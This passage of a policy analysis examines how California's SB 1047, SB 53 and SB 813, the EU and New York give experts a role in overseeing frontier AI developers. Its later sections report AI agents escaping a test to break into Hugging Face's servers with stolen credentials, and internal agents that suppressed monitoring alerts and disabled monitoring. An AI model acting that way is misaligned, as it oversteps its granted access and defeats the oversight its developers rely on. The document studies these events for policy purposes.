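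Virkkunen answers this kind of criticism by saying that enforcement has begun and that the Commission will take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. The Commission sent its first requests three weeks after gaining the power to do so, which is fast for EU enforcement. But the only formal steps it is known to have taken against OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents are requests for information, and more than four months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

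The Commission could lose in court if it moved straight to a fine while the scope of the testing exemption is unsettled. Evaluating a model already on the market would avoid most of that risk and show whether the companies' answers are accurate. It would also occupy much of a unit of about 40 people, so the letter's request for more capacity is probably more urgent than its call for tougher measures.

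## What could California's Board of Frontier Models have decided?

California's Board of Frontier Models could have stopped new AI rules from taking effect, but it could not have written rules itself. It would have had no power over any particular AI model, and developers would not have needed its permission to release one.

### Who would have sat on the Board

The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), creates a board of nine members from 1 January 2026.

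| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| One member of the open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One member of the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
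| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Two members with no specified background | Senate Rules Committee |

The Governor would have filled five of the board's nine seats. The bill has no voting rule, but California law normally lets a majority of the officials who share a power exercise it, so an approval would probably have needed five votes. The Governor's appointees could have approved a change on their own, but the Legislature's four appointees would have needed a vote from at least one of them. A governor who wanted to keep the existing rules might therefore have been able to do so by leaving seats empty.

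Members must be free of outside influence, take no instructions from anyone, and hold no job that is incompatible with their duties. But they serve "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, for up to eight consecutive years. A governor therefore could not lawfully tell a member how to vote, but could dismiss an appointee at any time without giving a reason, even if the real reason was a vote. Members of the EU's scientific panel have more protection, because the Commission can dismiss them only on limited grounds.

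The Governor could also appoint an executive officer to run the Board, again with Senate confirmation, and remove that person at will. The bill does not give the officer a vote, but it makes them responsible for everything needed to carry out the Board's work, which would probably have included its staff and agenda.

The Board would have sat inside the Government Operations Agency, whose rules it would have checked, and the Governor also appoints that agency's secretary. A governor determined to get a regulation approved would therefore have had authority over the official who drafted it, the official who ran the Board, and a majority of the Board's members.

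### How could an AI industry member qualify?

One seat is for someone from the AI industry, but no member may have a financial interest in an entity "subject to regulation by the board", when they join or during their term. The bill does not define a financial interest or specify which entities this covers.

Read literally, the ban would cover nobody, because the Board only approves rules that the agency writes. It makes more sense to apply the ban to the companies those rules affect. These include the developers of covered models and the firms that audit them. They may also include large cloud providers, which have to check on any customer who uses enough computing power to train a covered model.

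A current employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would almost certainly have failed this test, because California's general conflict-of-interest law treats a source of income as a financial interest. But most AI companies never spend $100 million on computing power for one model, so the Governor could have looked elsewhere:

- A start-up founder whose models were all well below the thresholds could have served, but would have had to leave the Board or the company if the start-up later trained a covered model.
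- An engineer at a company that builds products on other developers' models could have served too, although that company would depend on those developers for prices and access.
- A former employee of a leading developer could have qualified by selling all their shares. The bill has no waiting period, so they could have sold them the day before joining.

Small investments could have caused more problems than jobs. The ban set no minimum amount, and anyone with a broad stock market fund owns a little of Alphabet and Microsoft. A strict reading would have excluded most people with retirement savings, so the state would presumably have made an exception for diversified funds. Even then, the ban would have been stricter than the EU's rules, which allow experts to hold shares if they declare them.

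### The power to approve or block rules

The Board's one substantive power is in section 11547.6(g), a single sentence that requires its approval before the agency's regulations and guidance take effect. The agency has to issue three documents by 1 January 2027, and again every year after that:

- **Threshold regulations** set the amount of computing power that makes a model a covered model. The agency has to consider how much computing power went into models already identified as dangerous, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies.
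- **Auditing regulations** bind the outside auditors whom developers must hire each year.
- **Guidance** explains in more detail how developers should prevent unreasonable risks. Developers must consider it but do not have to follow it.

The auditing regulations and the guidance would also have had to be consistent with federal guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agency and the Board could therefore have added to the federal guidance but not contradicted it.

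The Board could not have amended a proposal, but it would have had some influence over the drafting, because an agency that expects a refusal has good reason to ask members beforehand what they would accept.

### What happens if the Board refuses

Suppose that in late 2026 the agency proposes raising the main threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations because it believes models just above the current threshold are harmless. Five members disagree, and the Board rejects the proposal.

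The original threshold would almost certainly have stayed in force. Under the bill's definition of a covered model, if the agency does not adopt a regulation before 1 January 2027, the original figures apply until it does.

The drafting leaves a small gap, though. The Board approves regulations that the agency has already "adopted", so if the Board blocked one, a developer could argue that the agency had still adopted it in time and that the original figures had lapsed. The law would then have no working threshold. A court would surely have avoided that result by holding that a blocked regulation does not count as adopted.

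| What the Board refuses to approve | What applies instead |
|---|---|
| The first threshold regulations | The original thresholds: 10^26 operations for training, 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning |
| Later threshold regulations | The last thresholds that the Board approved |
| The first auditing regulations | Best practices for auditors, which apply from 2026 |
| The first guidance | Industry best practices and federal guidance |

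A refusal preserves the existing rule, so it can leave the law either stricter or looser than the agency wanted. In this example, it keeps more models under the law. If the agency had proposed lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^25, a refusal would have kept some models outside the law. The Board also could not have demanded a lower threshold if its members saw a new danger in smaller models.

The Board also could not have changed the cost test. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the agency could change the compute thresholds but not the monetary ones. Computing power tends to get cheaper, and once it cost less than $100 million to train a model with 10^26 operations, new models of that size would have fallen outside the law. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the Legislature might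 then have to intervene.

The bill does not set a deadline for the Board's decision, require it to give reasons or let the agency override it. Several people could still have broken a deadlock:

- The agency could revise its proposal and try again.
- The Governor could replace up to five members, and the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee could replace two each.
- The Legislature could write a new threshold into the law.
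- A court could perhaps order the Board to make a decision if it refused to vote, but would not normally tell it what to decide.

The Governor's option was the strongest, because five new members could have approved the same regulation that the old ones had blocked. The Board formally had the final say over whether a proposed rule took effect, but it could have kept a rule blocked only as long as the Governor tolerated the refusal.

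A regulation might not have taken effect even if the board approved it. California's Office of Administrative Law normally reviews new state regulations and can reject one that is unclear or goes beyond the agency's legal authority.

### What the Board could not do

Suppose the Board's experts on AI safety and biological weapons both believe that a released model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The bill gives them no formal way to issue a warning. They could write to the Attorney General, as any Californian could, but the Attorney General would have no duty to reply.

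They would also have struggled to prove their case. The bill required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, but let them remove trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public. The Board, unlike the Attorney General, could not ask for the full versions. The bill also required developers to send the Attorney General annual compliance statements and to report any safety incident to that office within 72 hours of learning about it.

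This lack of evidence could have made the Board's main job harder as well. The thresholds are supposed to reflect how much computing power went into models that are likely to cause serious harm, but the bill gives neither the agency nor the Board a right to see developers' test results. The Attorney General might have shared some results, although the bill has no procedure for doing so.

A developer's employees would have had a clearer way to escalate a risk than the Board. They could have reported an unreasonable risk to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, with protection against retaliation, even if the model was too small for the law to cover. The bill counts contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks as employees, so an outside expert who helped a developer assess its model would have had the same protection. The Attorney General would not have had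 to act on the report.

### How a dispute over one model would have unfolded

Imagine that a developer finishes training a covered model in March 2026, and that several outside researchers think its safeguards against helping with biological weapons are too weak. Under the final text, the dispute could have gone through five stages:

1. **The developer assesses the model.** Before release, it has to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It must record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It must not release the model if the risk is unreasonable, but it makes that judgement itself.
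2. **A senior officer reports to the Attorney General.** Within 30 days of release, the developer submits a signed statement with the result of its assessment. The statement also has to assess the risk that the company's safety protocol will not be enough.
3. **An auditor checks compliance.** The developer hires an independent auditor once a year, so the audit may come months after the release. The auditor lists any violations and recommends improvements. As Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, the developer has to undergo the audit but does not have to adopt the recommendations.
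4. **The Attorney General decides whether to sue.** The researchers can send in their evidence, but they cannot make the Attorney General bring a case.
5. **A court decides whether the developer broke the law.** To judge whether the developer took reasonable care, the court can consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compares with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks.

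The Board would have had no part in any of these stages. It could have influenced them only in advance, by approving auditing rules and guidance.

The Attorney General could have asked the court for a civil penalty, an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it), or both. Unlike an injunction, a penalty would have required that the developer's violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

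Under the bill, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction without showing any harm or imminent risk, but would still have had to show that the developer was violating the law, for example by offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The judge would also have had discretion over whether to grant the injunction.

The California Legislature's earlier text of 3 July 2024 had these conditions the other way round.

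| | Text of 3 July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty for a developer's safety violation | Any violation from 2026 | Only after harm, or with an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Injunction | Only after harm, or with an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Any violation |
| Orders that the text names | Modify, shut down or delete the model | None |

The August amendments therefore made penalties harder to obtain and injunctions easier. Pluribus News reported the new limit on penalties, which developers had asked for. Anthropic warned that the Attorney General's broad power to seek injunctions before any harm was still "a vector for overreach", though it considered enforcement before harm much narrower in the final version than in the earlier one.

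The injunction matters more than the penalty for preventing a disaster, since a $10 million penalty might not deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model. The final text no longer names shutdown as a remedy, but a court could probably still have ordered one, because the bill allows any other relief the court considers appropriate.

### How the Board changed from draft to draft

Legislators added the Board after the bill was introduced. Early drafts relied on a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and the relationship between the two bodies changed twice in 2024.

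| Version | Who writes rules or guidance | The Board | Who advises the Attorney General on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | None | The Division |
| June and July | Frontier Model Division, in the Government Operations Agency | Five members, who supervise the Division | The Division |
| August (final) | Government Operations Agency | Nine members, who approve or block the rules | Nobody |

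According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, the Division's duties included reviewing developers' annual certifications, issuing safety standards and publishing anonymised incident reports.

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed giving the Division further powers to accredit auditors and change the compute thresholds. The committee recognised that these powers would let the Division decide which companies the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. It therefore placed a five-member Board above the Division, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community and one appointee from each house of the Legislature. The committee hoped this mix would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias".

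This origin helps explain why the Board had no escalation power. The committee created the Board to keep a powerful new regulator in check, which is a different job from warning a regulator about a dangerous model.

Senator Wiener removed the Division in August. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The amendments moved what the overview calls the Division's three most important responsibilities to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. They also enlarged the Board from five members to nine to add expertise. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the requirement for the Board to approve regulations was introduced at the same time.

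### Could the Frontier Model Division have raised an alarm?

The March, June and July versions of SB 1047 would have allowed the Division to advise the Attorney General on possible violations. This was the closest the bill came to letting specialists escalate a concern about a particular model.

The Division would have had much better evidence than the final Board. The July text would have required developers to send the Division their safety protocols and annual certifications, and to report each safety incident to it within 72 hours. If a developer certified that a model was safe but an incident report suggested otherwise, the Division could have compared the two and told the Attorney General.

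The Board could probably have started this process too, because the July text put the Division under its "direct supervision". A majority of the five members could presumably have asked the Division to examine a model and send its findings to the Attorney General. The Division also had to appoint a committee to advise the Governor on when to declare a state of emergency over AI.

None of this was a full escalation power, because the Attorney General had no duty to respond to the Division's advice. But the Attorney General would have found it awkward to ignore a written warning from the state's own specialists, especially if the model later caused harm.

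The August amendments gave the Board more members and a formal veto but removed the office that could investigate on its behalf. The smaller July version of the Board would probably have been more useful to anyone worried about a dangerous model.

Several pressures led to the Division's removal. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to eliminate it. The company argued that the Division would have a broad and vague mandate in a field without established best practices, and no experience of building frontier models. It also warned that the Division might follow a political agenda and end up harming start-ups. Anthropic wanted the state to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, and thought the Division would be unnecessary if the state stopped enforcing detailed standards beforehand. Cost may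 also have mattered, since Pluribus News reported that dropping the Division was likely to make the bill cheaper.

Anthropic's argument is a reasonable objection to letting a new office write binding standards, but a much weaker one to letting that office advise the Attorney General, because reading reports and pointing out possible violations imposes no new rules on developers. The Attorney General would have needed technical help to judge whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Legislators could have kept a small advisory team and dropped the rest of the Division.

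### What supporters and opponents thought of the Board

The public argument over SB 1047 was mostly about liability, compute thresholds and the Division, and the Board got much less attention. The Board's supporters mainly argued that members from different backgrounds would make the rules fairer and that the extra seats would bring in more expertise. The August overview also presented the Board as a way to oversee the agency that had taken over the Division's work.

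Anthropic did not mention the Board in either of its letters, although the Board was already in the bill when the company wrote the first one. In its August letter, Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it worried about the agency's new power over audits. The agency could use this power to set clear standards, but if it used the power badly, audits might not focus on the most important safety problems.

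The Board would have provided some protection against bad auditing rules, because its nine members were to include specialists in AI safety and cybersecurity, and at least five members would probably have had to approve the rules. But it could not have written better rules itself. If it had kept rejecting proposed rules, auditors would have had nothing more specific to follow than best practices, and the field had few established ones.

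Other opponents objected to the bill as a whole, so a different kind of board would not have met their objections. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent with a coalition of other organisations, called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and argued for a national approach instead. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly that the August amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but they still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

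### Did the veto have anything to do with the Board?

Newsom mentioned the Board once in his veto message, in his summary of the bill, and none of his reasons for the veto concerned it. He called it a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models". That better describes the July version, in which the Board supervised the office that received developers' reports. In the final text, the Board oversaw only the agency's rules.

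Besides objecting to thresholds based on size and cost, Newsom argued that the bill did not account for whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI capabilities are developing, and to keep pace with the technology.

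The last of these reasons is indirectly relevant to the Board, because the yearly threshold updates were the bill's main way of keeping up with the technology, and the Board could have improved or delayed them. The veto message does not discuss the updates, and they would have answered only part of Newsom's criticism. The agency and the Board could change how much computing power made a model a covered model, but only the Legislature could have replaced that test with one based on how people use the model.

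The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether Newsom would accept an expert board in a different law. He promised to work with technology experts, ethicists and academics on a new approach, but did not say whether they should have any formal power.

The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate had passed the final bill 29 to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The Assembly vote was 49 to 15, five votes short of two-thirds, according to the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Legislature did not override the veto.

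## Who challenges developers' safety claims under SB 53, which has no expert board?

SB 53 gives nobody the job of checking whether a developer's safety claims are true. Outside experts can criticise what a developer publishes, and employees can report a danger, but only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties. A court then decides whether the developer broke the law. SB 53 does not let any state office order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

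### What developers have to publish

The heaviest duties fall on large developers, the companies above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), each of them must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". Besides the company's capability thresholds and safeguard reviews, this document describes how it:

- manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally;
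- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- protects unreleased models from theft;
- responds to critical safety incidents.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

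A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can weaken a safeguard before explaining the change to the public.

Every developer above the compute threshold must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report covers only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they can report that they used none.

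Developers can remove trade secrets from these documents, along with anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted documents. SB 53 has no such provision, although the Attorney General could probably use general subpoena powers to get them during an investigation.

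### When a false or weak safety claim breaks the law

SB 53 holds developers to their own promises rather than to a state safety standard. It requires them to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks but does not prescribe particular standards, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as amended that September.

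Suppose a large developer releases a model and reports that its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks are adequate. Outside researchers then get around the safeguards in an afternoon. The legal consequences depend on what the developer had promised and reported:

- If its framework promised an outside test before release and the developer skipped the test, it broke the law.
- If it ran every test it had promised but set an easy pass mark, it probably complied, even if the model is dangerous.
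- If it reported that the safeguards had passed a test that they had failed, it may have made a materially false or misleading statement, which the law prohibits. It would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a precise promise is easier to break. But Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued in a letter to the committee that without SB 53, companies building more powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The law makes it harder for developers to quietly abandon their promises, but does little to strengthen promises that were too weak from the start.

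### What the state receives and whether it must respond

Some information goes to the state or the developer's own management instead of the public. The table shows each channel and any duty the recipient has to respond.

| Information | Deadline | Who receives it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services | Restrict access to it |
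| Developer's report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Review it |
| Developer's warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police | SB 53 sets no duty |
| Incident report from a member of the public | None | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, but it may review the report |
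| Employee's call to the state whistleblower hotline | None | Attorney General | Refer it to the appropriate authority |
| Employee's anonymous report inside a large developer | None | The developer | Update the employee every month |

The Office of Emergency Services has to review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 does not set a deadline for the review or require any action afterwards. The Office can pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, but none of them has to respond. A report can therefore reach senior officials without anyone becoming responsible for deciding what to do about the model.

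The risk summaries could be the most useful of these documents because they can reveal a danger before the public can use the model. But the Office does not have to review them, and the law does not require it to have staff who could judge whether a developer's reasoning is sound. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so outside experts cannot review them instead.

Outside researchers can report an incident through the public channel, but they have to explain why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, which is difficult when the developer holds most of the evidence. A report that a model has weak safeguards would not normally qualify, because the channel is for incidents that have already happened.

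### How employees can raise a concern

Employees have better evidence than outside researchers, and SB 53 gives strong protection to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

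An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can order temporary protection during the case and award attorney's fees if the employee wins.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. This is SB 53's most demanding duty to respond to concerns, but it falls on the company whose conduct is in question.

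Outside testers do not have the same protection as employees. An earlier version of the bill covered both employees and contractors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators removed contractors before the bill passed. In its September analysis, the committee acknowledged that this left out red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and auditors. SB 53 would therefore not protect an independent expert who broke a developer's confidentiality agreement to warn the Attorney General. Other laws might help, depending on the contract and the danger.

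### The Attorney General decides whether to sue

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report an incident as required;
- does not follow its own framework.

The court sets the penalty according to the severity of the violation. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation would be about 0.2% of annual revenue. Several violations could cost more, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them. If a developer runs an inadequate test on four models, a court would have to decide whether it committed one violation or four.

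SB 53's penalty provision applies only to large developers. A start-up above the compute threshold still has to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no penalty for failing to. The Attorney General might be able to use California's general unfair competition law against it, which treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

As under SB 1047, outsiders cannot force the Attorney General to sue or seek the penalties in court themselves. The courts have the final say on whether a developer broke the law, but they can rule only if the Attorney General decides to sue.

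SB 53 also does not authorise injunctions against unsafe models. The Attorney General has to rely on other laws to get a court order that changes how a developer operates.

### Who can change the definitions

The Department of Technology must make recommendations on SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider whether outsiders could verify that a company or model meets a definition. Outside verification would make it harder for a developer to avoid the law by misreporting its computing power.

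This lets outside experts contribute, but the department does not have to follow their advice, and only the Legislature can act on the department's recommendations. The department must review which models and developers the law covers, but not what counts as a critical safety incident, although it could presumably comment on that too.

ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 is too hard to update and that a federal law should let agencies set safety standards and hold companies to them. It recognises that California's Legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so relying on new legislation is probably less of a problem there than in Congress. But even an active legislature has to find time for the subject and assemble a majority, while models can change substantially within months.

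### What legislators removed from SB 53

Earlier versions of the bill gave outside auditors and the Attorney General more power. Large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer was following its own safety protocol, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later auditing bill. The developer would have had to provide any material reasonably necessary for the audit, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General.

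These audits would have let someone with access to internal records contradict the developer, and would have given the Attorney General evidence that outsiders cannot obtain. They would not have settled whether the developer's protocol was good enough.

The September 2025 analysis explains that legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. As well as dropping the audits and the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope by regulation, they:

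- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm;
- made the assessments of risks from internal use confidential.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weaker law to technology industry lobbying. The committee's account is consistent with that, although it does not link each change to a particular objection.

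In a letter about another auditing bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession, and that auditors needed common standards, credentials and consequences for misconduct. That is a good reason to delay mandatory audits, but the audit requirement removed from SB 53 would not have taken effect until 2030. Legislators could have kept the requirement and used those years to develop the standards.

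### The part played by the expert working group

Removing audits also took SB 53 further from the advice of the experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The leaders of that working group were Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

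The group's draft recommendations of March 2025 included independent model evaluations, risk disclosure and whistleblower protection, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). The group also asked lawmakers to consider whether the government needed a system for learning about harmful models. The final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, drew on empirical research, historical analysis, and modelling and simulations.

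SB 53 turned several of the working group's recommendations into law. For example, the group had recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and the Office of Emergency Services now accepts both. But the group couldn't force the Legislature to follow its recommendations, and the Legislature adopted only some of them. Under the final law, developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

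The working group's report cited the EU scientific panel's qualified alerts as a way to identify dangerous models that fall below fixed thresholds. It also urged policymakers to create ways to change both the thresholds and the metrics they are based on. The passage that the Assembly committee quotes does not call for a similar panel in California. To address updates, SB 53 has the Department of Technology make yearly recommendations, but these cannot bring an individual model under the law.

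### Did developers have to report the summer's incidents?

SB 53's first year has produced little public information about its incident reports. The reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start producing annual summaries until 2027. The summaries will go to the Legislature and the Governor without developers' names. They will cover only incidents the Office has reviewed, so a report from the public that it chooses not to review will not be counted.

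It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the July attack on Hugging Face to the Office, or whether Anthropic reported its own models' intrusions. They may not have had to. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
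- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent got into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Nothing made public suggests that the attack injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage, so only the category for deception seems relevant. Escaping from a test does not necessarily mean deceiving the developer, and the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no duty to report the attack, although the state might disagree.

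A later disclosure fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively and it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had to tell the state within 15 days of discovering it.

The law's reach is limited here because it defines incidents narrowly, not because it exempts testing. SB 53 expressly covers risks from internal use, so California avoids much of the EU's dispute about whether the AI Act applies before release. But a model can escape and attack another company without triggering a duty to report, as long as nobody is hurt and the other conditions are not met. The narrower definition legislators adopted in 2025 probably widened this gap.

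### The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, just under four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He argues that this makes the company a public nuisance, a long-established legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the public. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky conduct. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*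 (2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General's office.

The case directly challenges a developer's safety claims, but it is weak evidence that SB 53 works. The main claims concern public nuisance and deception, and it is not clear whether Bonta is also seeking penalties under SB 53. The older laws can lead to an order against the company, whereas SB 53 offers only a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 could still matter if OpenAI's published framework helps the state show that the company did not do what it promised.

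The lawsuit also shows that a motivated official can act without an expert board. California has gone further in response to the attack than the European Commission is known to have gone. But Bonta acted after an incident that made international news, and he will have to prove his case in court. An expert's warning about a less visible danger might not have led to an investigation.

### SB 813 and the rules for auditors

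In 2026 the Legislature again considered audits, which SB 53 does not require, in SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney. The version the Assembly committee considered on 1 July would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission by July 2027.

| Seat | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| AI business with more than 100 workers | Governor |
| AI business with fewer than 100 workers | Governor |
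| Accountant with experience of auditing AI | Governor |
| Academic who researches AI safety | Governor |
| Civil society representative | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers' representative | Senate Rules Committee |
| Attorney General, or someone the Attorney General designates | By virtue of office |

The Governor would have appointed four of the seven members. An earlier version gave the Governor five appointments and the Legislature none. McNerney agreed to change this after Encode, an advocacy group, argued that one branch of government should not have undue influence over safety standards.

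The commission would have written its own standards, whereas SB 1047's Board could only have approved or blocked another agency's rules. Auditors would have used a minimum standard to help check whether an AI system met California law. Specialist auditors, called independent verification organisations, would have used an advanced standard to assess whether a system substantially exceeded the legal minimum. The commission would also have written the criteria for choosing these specialists.

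The July text would also have required the commission to develop procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the state's register. The commission would have had to consider failures to follow standards, misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, and other conduct that cast doubt on an auditor's competence or integrity. Experts would have had some influence over who could check a developer's claims, but no power to check the claims themselves or demand action on a model.

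Breaking one of the commission's standards would not, by itself, have made a developer liable. If someone sued over harm from an AI system, proof that the system had passed an audit under those standards would have been relevant evidence but not a complete defence, which is a sensible balance.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. That problem is manageable, since the July text required the commission to convene working groups. The Chamber also pointed out that the bill did not specify whether the standards were advice or had to go through California's normal rulemaking process. This problem is more serious, because "voluntary" standards can become compulsory in practice if courts or other laws start to rely on them.

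Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that California was creating its own system before national and international standards were ready.

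It is less clear whether the signed law kept the commission. Neither Xinhua nor StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions it in describing the signed law, and legislators had changed the definition of an audit since July. The July text also would have transferred the commission's work to the e-Safety Advisory Commission if a separate bill created that body. The July text is therefore not a reliable guide to the commission's seats and powers under the final law.

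SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for auditors, but accounts of the signed laws do not describe any duty on frontier developers to hire one. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The bill that the Legislature sent to the governor gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, lets state officials read their reports, and requires developers to publish summaries.

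### Do experts have a formal role in New York's oversight office?

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office is supposed to assess large frontier developers and publish annual reports, so it could examine their claims more actively than California's Office of Emergency Services. It can draw on specialists, but outside experts do not appear to have a formal right to start a review, require a response or take part in the office's decisions.

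### California's proposals after the incidents

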